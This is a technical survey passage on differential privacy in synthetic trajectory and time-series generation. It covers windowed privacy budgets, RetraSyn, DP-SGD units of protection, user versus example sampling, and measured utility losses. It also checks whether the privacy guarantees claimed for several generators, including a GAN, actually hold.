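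A privacy proof doesn't cover a program that departs from it. AdaTrace, an earlier generator with a first-order Markov model, chooses one of three candidate distributions for the lengths of its trips. Wang and colleagues found that its code made this choice by comparing the candidates with the original data without adding noise. The code also used the same part of the privacy budget to compute both a mean and a median. They corrected this by dividing that part among the three computations before comparing AdaTrace with PrivTrace. Earlier results from the uncorrected code don't satisfy differential privacy at the ε reported for them.

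PrivTrace has a smaller privacy gap. It uses the exact number of trajectories to choose the grid size and to constrain its estimates of trips between cells. When neighbouring datasets are defined by adding or removing a trajectory, that number differs between them, so using it without noise incurs privacy loss. A noisy count would fix this and use only a small part of the privacy budget. Defining neighbours by replacing a trajectory would also fix it, but would require twice the noise.

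*DP-WHERE* treats two datasets as neighbours if they differ in all or only some of one user's calls. Removing only some calls could move the user's inferred home to another area and so change the commuting statistics of two areas, but the proof counts the privacy loss for only one. Removing the whole user affects only one area, so this step of the proof holds for user-level privacy under the usual add-or-remove definition.

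### Spreading a budget over a sliding window

A city that wants to publish new synthetic locations every hour indefinitely can use w-event privacy, which limits only the privacy budget spent within any w consecutive steps. Budget spent at least w steps ago becomes available again.

Kellaris and colleagues described several ways to divide the budget in 2014. Suppose the window is four hours long and ε = 1.

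| Rule | Budget for hours 1 to 5 | What the city publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A new table every hour, with four times the noise of a single release |
| Sampling | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | An accurate table that is up to three hours old |
| Distribution | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.06, 0.28 | New tables when needed, each with half of the budget left in the window |
| Absorption | 0, 0, 0.75, 0, 0 | A new table in hour 3, with the shares saved in hours 1 and 2 |

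Distribution and absorption both use part of ε to test privately whether the data have changed enough to justify a new table. The figures above exclude that part. If little has changed, the city repeats the previous table, which uses no more of ε. Under absorption, when the city uses budget from other hours for a new table, it must then skip the same number of hours, which is why hours 4 and 5 have no budget.

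Distribution works well if changes are rare, since the first new table after a quiet period gets half of ε. During a busy period its noise grows quickly, because each successive table gets only half of the remaining budget. Absorption spreads the budget more evenly across the hours but can miss a sudden change just after publishing a table.

### RetraSyn

*Real-Time Trajectory Synthesis with Local Differential Privacy* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents RetraSyn, which generates trajectories while the real ones are still in progress. Its privacy is local, meaning that each user's device adds noise before sending anything. The unit it protects is any w consecutive steps of one user's stream. The word "local", also in the title of *Risk-aware Road-network Trajectory Synthesis under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), specifies where the noise is added but not which unit is protected.

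At each step, a device can report a move between neighbouring cells (or a stay in the same cell), the start of a stream or its end. On the default grid of 36 cells, there are 256 possible moves, 36 starts and 36 ends, or 328 states. The device encodes its state as 328 bits with a single one. It then sends that bit as a one with probability 1/2, and turns each zero into a one with probability 1/(exp(ε) + 1). From n reports, the server can estimate the share of users in each state with a variance of

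4 exp(ε) / (n (exp(ε) − 1)²).

There are two ways to keep each user's privacy budget within ε over any w consecutive steps. All users can report at every step with a budget of ε/w, or a different group can report at each step with the full ε and then wait until w steps have passed. With 10,000 active users, ε = 1 and an even division, the formula gives these standard deviations for the estimated share of a state.

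| Window length w | Dividing the budget | Dividing the users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (event level) | 1.9 percentage points | 1.9 percentage points |
| 10 | 20 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 40 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 100 | 13.6 |

Dividing the budget makes the error grow in proportion to w, while dividing the users makes it grow only with the square root of w. Even the smaller error is large relative to the average state's share of 0.3%. RetraSyn therefore updates a state's estimate only if the state appears to have changed by more than the expected noise. It then extends each synthetic trip by one cell or ends it, according to the current estimates, and adds or removes trips until their number matches the number of active users.

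Hu and colleagues tested RetraSyn on Beijing taxis and two simulated datasets. They measured the difference between real and synthetic distributions on a scale from 0 for identical to 0.69 for no overlap. At ε = 1 and a window of w = 20, the version that divides the users had an error of 0.13 for the taxis' locations and 0.40 for their moves between cells. Dividing the budget gave 0.14 and 0.41. They observed "a mild decline" in utility as the window grew from 10 to 50.

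That decline is smaller than the table of standard deviations would suggest. One likely reason is that RetraSyn keeps most of its old estimates, so much of its error comes from outdated values and the coarse grid rather than from fresh noise, and its estimates are rough even with a short window. Consistent with this, raising ε from 0.5 to 2 reduced the error in the taxis' locations by only 7%.

Protection also depends on the length of a step. The default of w = 20 steps covers 3 hours and 20 minutes of the taxi data, which has ten-minute steps. In the simulated data for the city of Oldenburg, with steps of about 15 seconds, it covers about five minutes, which is shorter than many complete trips.

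Someone followed for L steps has a total privacy loss of at most ⌈L/w⌉ · ε, where the brackets mean rounding up. The taxi data span 886 steps, so at w = 20 and ε = 1 the loss for a taxi that shares its location throughout is at most 45. The full guarantee still covers a secret that fits into one window, such as a single visit to a clinic. It is weaker for a home address, which appears in a new window every night, so the loss over 100 nights can reach 100ε even if each window covers a whole night.

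Hu and colleagues start a new stream after every gap in a taxi's data, which turned 10,357 taxis into 232,640 streams. The average stream has 13.6 points and fits within the default window. But if the program treats a returning taxi as a new user, the taxi can report twice within w steps and exceed the ε for that window. To prevent this, the server would have to store each taxi's last reporting time across gaps. The server also tracks who is active, so the guarantee can hide where someone is but not whether that person is sharing a location.

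### Protecting one kind of place

Element-level privacy, which treats all of a user's visits to one kind of place as a single unit, would protect a recurring place better than a window does. In the sixteen-point table, removing Ana's clinic visits deletes rows 3 and 5 and changes a count of points per place by 2, compared with 7 for removing all her data. The noise would therefore depend on a cap on each user's visits to one kind of place, which could be much lower than a cap on all their points.

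Counts of steps between places need more noise than this suggests. Removing a visit from the middle of a trip deletes the two steps it belongs to and creates a new step between the places before and after it, so each visit can change the counts by a total of 3.

The unit also excludes the neighbouring points. Without the clinic visits, the table still has Ana at the station at 9 and at the market at 14, which may suggest where she went in between if few other places lie near both. If someone has several secrets, the stated ε applies to each kind of place separately, and the combined privacy loss can be as high as the sum of those ε values.

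Element-level privacy is hard to provide partly because it requires classifying places. A public map can identify clinics, but whether a place is a home depends on the person, and a program would have to infer that from the records the guarantee is meant to hide.

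## Which unit does private training protect when a model learns from sequences?

Developers usually make a neural generator private by adding noise during training, because it has no table of counts to add noise to. The usual method, DP-SGD, also limits how far one training example can move the network's weights. The guarantee therefore protects one training example, so whoever divides the data into examples also chooses the unit of privacy. An example can be a whole trip, a hundred steps cut from a longer series, or everything one person recorded.

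### How one training step works

Before training, a developer sets a clipping length C, a noise multiplier σ, an expected batch size B and a number of steps T. Ponomareva and colleagues describe each step of DP-SGD on a dataset of N examples as follows.

1. Each example enters the batch with probability B/N.
2. The program computes a separate gradient gᵢ for every example in the batch.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than C, dividing gᵢ by max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
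4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate, and divides the result by B.
5. It moves the weights a small distance against this noisy average.

After the last step, an accounting program combines the privacy losses of all T steps into one ε and δ.

Clipping limits the sensitivity of the sum in step 4, so adding or removing one example changes it by at most C, however unusual the example is. The procedure works the same way whatever an example contains. If each trip in the sixteen-point table is an example, removing trip A1 takes out one gradient, while removing Ana takes out up to three and can change the sum by as much as 3C.

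The accounting also relies on the random choice of the batch. If a step would have an ε of 1 for an example certain to be in the batch, its ε falls to ln(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)), or about 0.017, when the example has only a 1% chance of being included. This reduction is correct only if 1% is the chance of inclusion for the unit that the guarantee covers. When a person has a hundred examples in the dataset, a batch is far more likely to include at least one of them than any particular one.

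The noise in step 4 does not grow with the batch, so it has less effect in large batches, but large batches require a dataset with many units. Ponomareva and colleagues put the minimum for private fine-tuning of language models at tens of thousands of units. By that standard, GeoLife, with 18,670 trips from 182 users, is roughly large enough for trajectory-level privacy but about a hundred times too small for user-level privacy.

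### When windows overlap

Many time series are too long to serve as single examples, so developers cut them into windows. Suppose a series has 1,000 steps and the model takes 100 at a time. Starting a new window at every step gives 901 windows, and a reading from the middle of the series appears in 100 of them. If DP-SGD treats each window as an example and guarantees ε = 0.1 per window, group privacy gives only ε = 10 for that reading. The gap is even larger for a whole person. In the EEG data that Johansson and colleagues attacked, each person had 14,881 overlapping windows.

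If the windows don't overlap, the same series yields ten examples and each reading belongs to only one of them. A hospital stay of 14 steps can still straddle a boundary and affect two examples, and the full series affects all ten.

How a trip is cut into windows also matters. If a program cuts after every hundredth record, removing one record moves all later records up by one place and changes every later window. Cutting by clock time avoids this.

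Developers of language models must also choose a unit. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model that a Google team trained from scratch with DP-SGD, at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The team split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a unit can hold part of a document or several documents. A document can also occur up to seven times in the training data, and each copy of a sequence is a separate unit under the guarantee. By group privacy, seven identical sequences together have an ε of up to 14 and a δ of about 0.00002. Readers can make this conversion only if the developer states the unit, as the team does here, rather than just an ε for "the training data".

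### Choosing a series before a window

To build a training batch, common forecasting software chooses some of the series, draws one or more windows from each, and splits every window into a context that the model sees and a forecast that it must predict. Schuchardt and colleagues worked out how much privacy this procedure provides. Treating windows as unrelated examples underestimates the privacy loss for a single reading, while assuming that every window contains the reading overestimates it.

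Under the definitions described earlier, neighbouring datasets differ in one series, within w consecutive steps for w-event privacy and at any w steps for w-user privacy. The name "w-user" is misleading for most personal data. If each series is one household's hourly electricity use, w-user privacy with w = 8 protects any eight readings, not the household's whole record.

Let L be the length of a series, L_C the length of the context and L_F that of the forecast. The software adds L_C zeros to the front of the series so that the model can also learn to predict its first steps. A window can then start at L − L_F + 1 positions, and a step in the middle of the series lies in L_C + L_F of these windows. The probability that a randomly drawn window contains that step is therefore

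r = (L_C + L_F) / (L − L_F + 1).

For L = 1,000, L_C = 90 and L_F = 10, this is 100/991, or about 0.10. Steps near the ends of the series appear in fewer windows and so have a lower probability.

Schuchardt and colleagues protect more than one step by replacing the numerator with L_C + L_F + w − 1 for w-event privacy and with w(L_C + L_F) for w-user privacy. In the example, the w-user numerator is much larger.

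| Steps protected (w) | Chance that a window contains any of them, if consecutive | Highest chance, if scattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 50% |
| 14 | 11% | 100% |
| 100 | 20% | 100% |

Protecting one long hospital stay is therefore only slightly harder than protecting one day, because a window that contains one day of the stay usually contains others. Protecting scattered visits is much harder, because ten visits can be enough for every window to contain at least one.

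Now suppose the program goes through all series in a fixed order and draws one window from each. With probability 1 − r, the window misses the protected step and the training step reveals nothing about it. Otherwise, changing the step's value can turn the clipped gradient around completely, a change of up to 2C. With lengths measured in units of C, the worst case is the difference between noise centred on 0 and the mixture

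(1 − r) · N(0, σ²) + r · N(2, σ²).

Schuchardt and colleagues prove that this bound is exact, so no better analysis could reduce the ε of this procedure without further assumptions.

Choosing the series at random adds further protection. With 320 series and batches of 32 windows from different series, a given series has a 10% chance of being in the batch, and a given reading has about a 1% chance. Ordinary DP-SGD accounting would calculate the chance from the 317,120 possible windows as 32/317,120, or about 0.01%, which is about a hundred times too low for a guarantee about single readings.

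### Why one window per series leaks least

A batch of 32 windows could also consist of eight windows from each of four series. Each series would then appear in fewer batches but contribute more windows to each of them.

| Windows per series | Chance that the series is in the batch | Chance that the step is in at least one window | Chance that it is in two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 0% |
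| 8 | 1.25% | 0.7% | 0.24% |

The time step appears in 0.01 windows per batch on average in both cases. But with eight windows per series, several gradients can depend on the same reading at once, and together they can change by up to 16C. Such large privacy losses are rare in any one training step but accumulate over a long run. In calculations by Schuchardt and colleagues, a single training step could leak slightly less with several windows per series if ε was very small. After 100 steps, one window per series leaked less throughout the range they examined.

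If the program goes through the series in a fixed order, using one window per series provably gives the lowest privacy loss per epoch (one pass through all the series). It also means fewer training steps per epoch, so the same amount of training takes more epochs. Even so, two epochs with one window per series leaked less than one epoch with two windows per series, and the same was true for larger numbers of epochs and windows.

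### Results for forecasting models

Schuchardt and colleagues trained four kinds of forecasting network on three public datasets. Their error score compares the predicted distribution with the actual value, and lower is better. The table shows the best network in each case. The privacy guarantee, measured by ε with δ = 10⁻⁷, covers one reading in one series. The last column shows simple methods without privacy protection, which either repeated the value from a day earlier or used exponential smoothing.

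| Dataset | Series | Error at ε = 0.5 | Error at ε = 1 | Error without privacy | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic, hourly | 862 | 0.157 | 0.145 | 0.124 | 0.251 |
| Electricity use, hourly | 321 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.064 |
| Solar power, every 10 minutes | 137 | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.654 | 1.120 |

Strong event-level privacy raised the error by 10% to 27%, and the networks still did at least as well as the simple methods. These results are good, but the protected unit is tiny. The electricity series cover 26,304 hours (three years), and most models used 48-hour windows, so a window has only a 0.2% chance of containing a particular hour.

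Schuchardt and colleagues also tested protecting up to eight scattered readings instead of one, at ε = 4. The lowest error rose from 0.142 to 0.166 for traffic and from 0.061 to 0.066 for electricity, where it was slightly worse than that of exponential smoothing.

Even this covers only eight hours of a customer's three years. To protect the whole series, r would have to be 1, about 550 times as high as for one hour. Only the random choice of customers would then add protection, and with batches of 128 from 321 customers, each customer would have a 40% chance of being in any given batch. The experiments therefore show that private training can work well for short events in long series, but they give little evidence about whether it can protect a customer's entire record.

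The third stage, the split into context and forecast, provides a smaller privacy gain. If one person can change each value by at most v, the program can add fresh noise to the values every time it draws a window. The noisy value will then sometimes be the same with or without that person's contribution. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2v in both context and forecast, the chance that a step leaks falls to about a fifth.

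Adding noise only to the forecast has less effect. In the example with 90 steps of context and 10 of forecast, even unlimited noise would only reduce r from 10% to about 9%. When Schuchardt and colleagues tested this, the best error at ε = 0.5 fell slightly, from 0.156 to 0.154 for traffic and from 0.064 to 0.061 for electricity.

### What carries over to generators

Most of the analysis does not depend on forecasting. For the first two stages, what matters is that each window produces one clipped gradient. The results should therefore also hold for a diffusion model or another generator that trains on random windows from long series. Without the zeros at the front, windows of W steps give

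r = W / (L − W + 1)

for a step in the middle, or 11% for L = 1,000 and W = 100. The program has to draw its windows at random during training, as the proofs assume. Cutting the series once and shuffling the pieces would need a different calculation.

A generator that learns from complete trips gains nothing from the second stage, because every example contains all the steps of its trip. Its guarantee is at the trajectory level. The third stage carries over to generators that predict later steps from earlier ones. But a generator that learns to reconstruct its own input uses each value as both input and target, so the argument about noise would need a new proof.

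The guarantee covers only the trained weights, so a forecast based on a real series can still reveal information about that series, as can a synthetic series that continues a real one. Schuchardt and colleagues protect such forecasts separately by adding noise to the input.

They also cite several earlier time-series generators that used DP-SGD without such a tailored analysis. Unless their developers show otherwise, the reported ε is best read as applying to one training example, whatever its length.

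### Sampling time steps without training a model

An older method uses a random sample of time steps to protect everything one person contributed to a series. In *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling in Time Domain*, Koga, Meehan and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an organisation that wants to publish a single series of counts, such as the number of cars passing a sensor in each five-minute interval. They assume that nobody appears in more than I of the T steps, so removing one person changes the series by at most √I in Euclidean distance.

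Their program keeps each step with probability p, adds Gaussian noise to the counts it kept and fills the gaps by interpolation. It is unlikely to keep nearly all of one person's steps. For T = 1,800, I = 180 and p = 0.1, it keeps 18 of the person's steps on average, and the probability that it keeps more than 53 is below one in a million. The sensitivity therefore falls from 13.4 to about 7.3, and the small chance of exceeding 7.3 adds to δ.

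Koga and colleagues protected a person's whole contribution to the series at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.0001. Their method reduced the average error for a Californian road sensor from 93 cars with ordinary Gaussian noise to 43. The error for daily visits to the busiest venue in the Gowalla check-in data fell from 33 to 17. The method works when neighbouring counts are similar enough to fill in the gaps. It did worse than ordinary noise on simulated series that changed quickly between measurements.

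The guarantee depends on the limit I, which the program assumes but does not enforce. Koga and colleagues set I to a tenth of the steps, or 73 days for Gowalla. The most frequent visitor to the busiest venue stayed within that limit, checking in on 63 days, but someone at another of the top 15 venues checked in on 208 days. For that person, the guarantee would be weaker, because ε would rise by a factor of √(208/73), from 0.5 to about 0.84, and δ would also rise.

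A generator could learn from the published series without further privacy loss, because that would be post-processing. It could then produce realistic counts for the sensor, but not individual trips. Schuchardt and colleagues use random time steps differently. Their program reads the data again at every training step, and chance determines how often it encounters the protected readings.

### Two routes to user-level training

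The most direct way to make the user the protected unit is to join all of that person's records into one example. This is impractical for long histories and changes the examples the model learns from. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy in systems that retrieve documents for language models, notes a similar side effect when a system merges a patient's records into one document. Researchers have therefore focused on two ways to keep the examples separate.

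With example sampling, the developer keeps at most G examples per user and permanently discards the rest. Ordinary DP-SGD then runs on the remaining examples, with enough noise to hide a group of G examples. With the tight accounting described earlier, this noise grows roughly in proportion to G. The same training run gives each single example a stronger guarantee, and the developer can report both guarantees.

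With user sampling, each step draws users instead of examples. For every user u in the batch, the program takes a set Sᵤ of up to G examples, computes the average gradient

ḡᵤ = (1/|Sᵤ|) · Σ ∇f(θ, z), over all z in Sᵤ,

and clips this average to length C. Here f is the error of a network with weights θ on example z. The program then adds up the clipped averages and adds noise. Each user can change the sum by at most C, whether the average comes from one example or fifty, so the privacy accounting is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD with users in place of examples.

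User sampling also suits sequences because it puts all of a person's overlapping windows into one clipped average, so the overlap cannot increase that person's privacy loss. It can draw different windows each time it samples a person, whereas example sampling with a cap of 16 windows per person would permanently discard 99.9% of the 14,881 windows per person in the EEG data.

The two routes differ in how much noise they add for the same amount of computation. Suppose each step can compute B gradients. User sampling then has room for only B/G users, so its noise is spread over fewer contributions. Charles and colleagues show that example sampling adds less noise if

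σ_E · C_E < G · σ_U · C_U,

where the subscripts E and U stand for example and user sampling. The outcome depends on how similar a user's examples are. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, so their average can be shorter by a factor of up to √G and C_U can be smaller. If they all point the same way, averaging doesn't shorten them. User sampling then probably adds no less noise than example sampling when it uses all of each user's examples, as the conjecture by Charles and colleagues implies.

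In mobility data, a person's daily commutes probably produce similar gradients, and two windows that share 99 of their 100 steps almost certainly do. User sampling may therefore reduce noise less for habitual movement than for varied text.

### Which route works better on text?

Two teams compared these routes in 2024 by fine-tuning language models. Charles and colleagues used a model with 350 million parameters, and Chua and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 125 million. Both teams measured privacy for whole users or the nearest equivalent.

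| Data | Unit | Number of units | ε for one unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow posts | User | 342,477 | 1 to 64 | User sampling at least as good in every setting |
| CC-News articles | Website | 8,759 | 1 to 32 | User sampling better in many settings |
| Enron emails | Sender | about 18,000 | 0.5 to 8 | User sampling better by 0.03 to 0.20 points of perplexity |
| BookSum summaries | Book | about 180 | 0.5 to 8 | User sampling better by up to 0.12, but worse by 0.02 at ε = 8 |

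Charles and colleagues tested 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 gradients per step. On Stack Overflow, user sampling had its largest advantage over example sampling when ε was small and the number of gradients was large. On CC-News, user sampling benefited more than example sampling from extra computation, but less from a larger number of users.

Two accounts of the CC-News experiments differ on whether user sampling works better under strong privacy. Charles and colleagues reported in 2024 that it did especially well when ε was small. In their 2025 summary for Google, Ganesh and Charles wrote that it was not the better choice when privacy was stronger. The summary lists the work under a new title, so the experiments may have changed. In both accounts, example sampling is better when the computing budget is small. The CC-News figures assume ten times as many websites as the dataset contains, so the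 stated ε values do not apply to the real data.

The differences Chua and colleagues found are too small to show whether user sampling or example sampling is better. On the Enron emails at ε = 8, user sampling had the better perplexity in the main comparison, 28.32, but example sampling reached 28.23 elsewhere in the paper when it used each sender's longest emails.

The comparison also put example sampling at a disadvantage because, when a sender had too few emails, the program repeated some to reach the cap. Half of the senders had at most two emails, while the cap was as high as ten. Privacy had a much larger effect than the choice between example and user sampling, since user sampling without privacy reached a perplexity of 18.64.

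The cap on examples per user was harder to choose for example sampling than for user sampling. With example sampling on the Enron emails at ε = 1, a cap of five emails per sender gave better results than two or ten, because a higher cap adds data but also requires more noise. With user sampling, a higher cap does not require more noise, and a cap of ten gave the best results at most privacy levels.

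Charles and colleagues found that the median number of examples per user was a good cap for example sampling on both of their datasets. For user sampling, it was better to use extra computation to sample more users before taking more examples from each. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, taking more than one example per user was worthwhile only once a batch contained 512 users.

Chua and colleagues also examined a more advanced form of user sampling by Asi and Liu, which can add less noise if different users' average gradients are close together. Like the saving that Levy and colleagues derived, it helps most when users resemble each other. For the method to help, the typical distance between these gradients had to be below a tenth of the clipping length, but in these datasets it was about as large as the clipping length. People who live and work in different places may well produce gradients that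 are just as far apart.

No comparable test of example sampling and user sampling seems to exist for trajectories or time series. The choice for a generator may depend as much on practical matters as on accuracy. Example sampling needs few changes to existing software, while user sampling needs a data pipeline that can quickly find all the records of a randomly chosen person. A developer whose accounting assumes independent draws also has to sample that way, instead of shuffling the data as both teams did. The VaultGemma team drew examples independently and padded or trimmed each batch to a fixed size, with padding making up less than 2% of a batch.

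## How much utility do neural trajectory generators lose?

The most detailed measurements of how much utility a trajectory generator loses under private training treat each trajectory as one training example. In *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model (DiffTraj), a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a generative adversarial network (GAN), each with and without DP-SGD. A VAE learns to compress trips into short codes and rebuild them, and generates new trips by decoding random codes. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce trips that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. All three models used similar building blocks, so differences in their results should mostly reflect the type of model.

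Buchholz and colleagues used 1,559,209 taxi trips in Porto, with 100 points each, and 69,504 GeoLife trajectories, with 200 points each. In each of five runs, they trained on 80% of the trajectories for about 100,000 steps, then compared 3,000 synthetic trips with 3,000 real ones from the remaining 20%. They averaged the results across runs. The private models had a trajectory-level ε of 10, with a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for Porto and 6 × 10⁻⁶ for GeoLife. They chose the largest ε they considered realistic because smaller values reduce utility too much.

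### Eleven ways to compare trips

Three of the study's eleven metrics compare where points lie on the map. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the share of points in each cell of a 64 × 64 grid and is zero if the shares are identical. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the real and synthetic points onto many lines and averages how far the points would have to move along each line to match. The Hausdorff distance depends only on the point in either set that lies farthest from the other set.

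Range queries count the points within 50 m to 1 km of 200 random places and give the average relative error. The hotspot metric marks the busiest 5% of cells on a 128 × 128 grid, once for the real data (A) and once for the synthetic data (B), and computes their overlap as

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

which is 1 if the hotspots are the same and 0 if they have no cell in common.

Three other metrics measure how close each synthetic trip is to one real trip: the Hausdorff distance, the average distance between corresponding points, and dynamic time warping, which allows one trip to run faster or slower than the other. Trips generated from pure noise have no natural partner, so the program looks for the pairing with the smallest total distance. If a model starts from features of a real trip, the program uses that trip as the partner. Scores for the two kinds of model are therefore not comparable.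 A very good score can also mean that the model copied real trips, since an exact copy would score perfectly.

The remaining metrics apply the JSD to the distances people travelled, the diameters of their trips (the largest distance between any two points) and the pairs of start and end cells on a 16 × 16 grid.

### The diffusion model with and without privacy

The table shows results for the unconditional diffusion model, which uses no real data at generation time. Lower is better except for hotspot overlap.

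| Metric | Porto, no privacy | Porto, trajectory-level ε = 10 | GeoLife, no privacy | GeoLife, trajectory-level ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the map (JSD) | 0.041 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.404 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 0.0033 | 0.0027 | 0.0097 | 0.0392 |
| Range-query error | 11% | 15% | 12% | 44% |
| Hotspot overlap | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Distance travelled (JSD) | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.104 | 0.103 |
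| Trip diameter (JSD) | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.205 |
| Start and end cells (JSD) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

For Porto, the private model's output keeps the city's overall shape and most of its hotspots but loses the road network. Buchholz and colleagues think such data could serve applications that need only coarse densities. Trip lengths degraded much more than the map, with an error nine times as high, so an analyst who checked only a heat map would overestimate the data's quality.

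The synthetic data generated privately from GeoLife are largely unusable. Porto has 22 times as many trajectories as GeoLife, but training took about the same number of steps on both. If batches were the same size, each GeoLife trajectory would appear in about 22 times as many batches, so the same ε would require more noise.

One result for Porto, the sliced Wasserstein distance, improved slightly under DP-SGD. Buchholz and colleagues treat this as an outlier, but the distance was also no higher than the non-private value at a trajectory-level ε of 5 or 20, so chance in one set of runs is not the only possible explanation. The metric mainly penalises points that are far from where they should be, so a model that blurs streets but puts the right number of points in each district can score well on it while the JSD on a fine grid gets worse.

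Larger privacy budgets improved results much more on GeoLife than on Porto. On GeoLife, hotspot overlap rose from 0.08 at a trajectory-level ε of 5 to 0.57 at 20 and 0.64 at 50. The JSD fell from 0.432 to 0.289 and 0.263, still more than twice its value without privacy. On Porto, raising ε from 5 to 20 reduced the JSD only from 0.108 to 0.104, whereas training without DP-SGD reduced it to 0.041. If noise were the main problem on Porto, quadrupling the budget should have helped more. The lost utility may come partly from clipping, which shortens gradients at any ε, or from training settings that the team could not fully tune. Training the unconditional diffusion model on Porto took 28 hours with privacy and three without.

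### How the other models compare

The next table adds the other unconditional networks and PrivTrace, which samples trips from noisy counts of steps between cells. Arrows show the change from no privacy to a stated trajectory-level ε of 10. PrivTrace ran only at this ε.

| Model | Porto, JSD | Porto, hotspot overlap | GeoLife, JSD | GeoLife, hotspot overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.041 → 0.105 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 0.113 → 0.404 | 0.83 → 0.26 |
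| VAE | 0.061 → 0.205 | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.146 → 0.372 | 0.78 → 0.56 |
| GAN | 0.109 → 0.107 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.264 → 0.220 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| PrivTrace | 0.472 | 0.67 | 0.300 | 0.79 |

All three networks beat PrivTrace on Porto. On GeoLife, PrivTrace found the hotspots better than any of them, and only the GAN had a lower JSD. The comparison may be unfair to PrivTrace, because Buchholz and colleagues used the fixed settings in its published code, which differ from the paper. They kept these settings because the paper's formulas produced so many cells that the program never finished. Even with the code's settings, a run took 94 hours.

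Unlike the other models, the GAN seems to lose no utility when trained with privacy. Buchholz and colleagues offer two explanations. Without privacy, they updated the discriminator five times for every generator update, so the generator got only 20,000 updates instead of 100,000. They also applied DP-SGD only to the generator, which has about half as many weights as the other models and so receives less noise in total. However, it is unclear whether adding noise only to the generator is enough to provide the stated guarantee.

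### Does the GAN's guarantee hold?

In ordinary DP-SGD, removing one training example changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping threshold C. In a GAN, the generator turns a batch of random inputs into synthetic trips, the discriminator scores them, and each score produces one gradient for the generator. Real trips affect these gradients only through the discriminator's weights.

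In the 2025 study, the discriminator learned from real trips without clipping or noise. Removing one real trip can therefore change the discriminator's weights, and so change every gradient in the generator's batch. In the worst case, each of the B gradients, clipped to norm C, reverses direction, and their sum changes by 2BC. DP-SGD calibrates its noise to a change of only C, so with a batch of 128 the change is 256 times too large.

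For example, suppose only one trip in the data goes to a remote farmhouse, and the discriminator has learned to score anything near it as real. Because of that one trip, all 128 gradients could pull the generator towards the farmhouse. Their combined length could be up to 128C, while the noise in that direction might have a standard deviation of only about C.

The guarantee also loses its amplification by subsampling, because once the discriminator has trained on a trip, that trip can affect all its later scores.

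Buchholz and colleagues argue that the design is safe because generation does not involve the discriminator, which must stay secret. But keeping the discriminator secret doesn't remove what the generator has already learned from it. They formally claim a trajectory-level guarantee for every model trained with DP-SGD, but the standard proof they rely on does not cover this GAN, so the stated trajectory-level ε of 10 does not follow. The actual leak may be small, since one trip among a million rarely changes a discriminator much, but they don't test this with an attack.

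In their 2024 review, Buchholz and colleagues rejected a similar argument. They found that another model, DP-TrajGAN, violated differential privacy because its discriminator received real trajectories without noise and passed information about them to the generator. The 2025 GAN adds noise at that point, but the amount is calculated as if each trip affected only one gradient.

Other designs avoid the problem, usually by applying DP-SGD to the discriminator, where each real trip contributes only one gradient. *Private Post-GAN Boosting* (2020) explains that every version of the discriminator is then private, and so is the generator, because training it is post-processing. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021), a survey, adds that the discriminator is usually the simpler network. The drawback is that the noise makes the discriminator less useful for training the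 generator. *Private GANs, Revisited* (2023) reports that training the discriminator for more steps between generator updates restores much of its accuracy and improves the results.

Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, also train the discriminator without noise, but their accounting covers the whole batch. They add separate noise to the signal that each artificial example sends back to the generator. All B signals can change by 2C, a joint Euclidean change of 2C√B, so each step costs

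2Bλ/σ²

in Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes it easy to add up the losses of many steps. Here λ is the order of the Rényi measure and σ is the noise multiplier. DP-SGD adds noise only once, to the sum, so the same reasoning gives a cost of 2B²λ/σ². For a batch of 128, σ = 1 and 100,000 steps, this bound on ε is in the billions.

To limit the privacy loss, Chen and colleagues split the data among many discriminators and train the generator against one chosen at random in each step. With 1,000 discriminators, a given trip can affect only about one step in a thousand. *DTGAN* (2021), which describes a similar generator for tables, notes that each discriminator then gets too little training, and cites earlier advice to pretrain them all with an ordinary generator.

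Whole-batch accounting already assumes that every signal in the batch changes, so removing a hundred trips causes no more privacy loss than removing one, provided that all of them belong to the same discriminator. Assigning people rather than trips to discriminators would therefore give user-level privacy with the same noise. Chen and colleagues propose this for data that stay on users' devices. Their experiments used small images, with an ε of 10 per image. A classifier trained on their synthetic handwritten digits recognised 80% of real digits, compared with 99% for one trained on real digits.

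The 2025 study's results for neural generators on small datasets look less favourable when the GAN is excluded. On GeoLife, neither unconditional network with a valid privacy guarantee beat PrivTrace on the JSD or on hotspots.

### Real data at generation time

DP-SGD protects only the training data, but many generators also use real data when they produce new trips. The original version of DiffTraj takes eight features of a real trip, including its departure time, length, average speed, and start and end cells, and generates a trip that matches them. The synthetic trip can therefore reveal where and when a real one began, even if the model was trained with DP-SGD. These features greatly improve utility, reducing the sliced Wasserstein distance by 84% on Porto without differential privacy.

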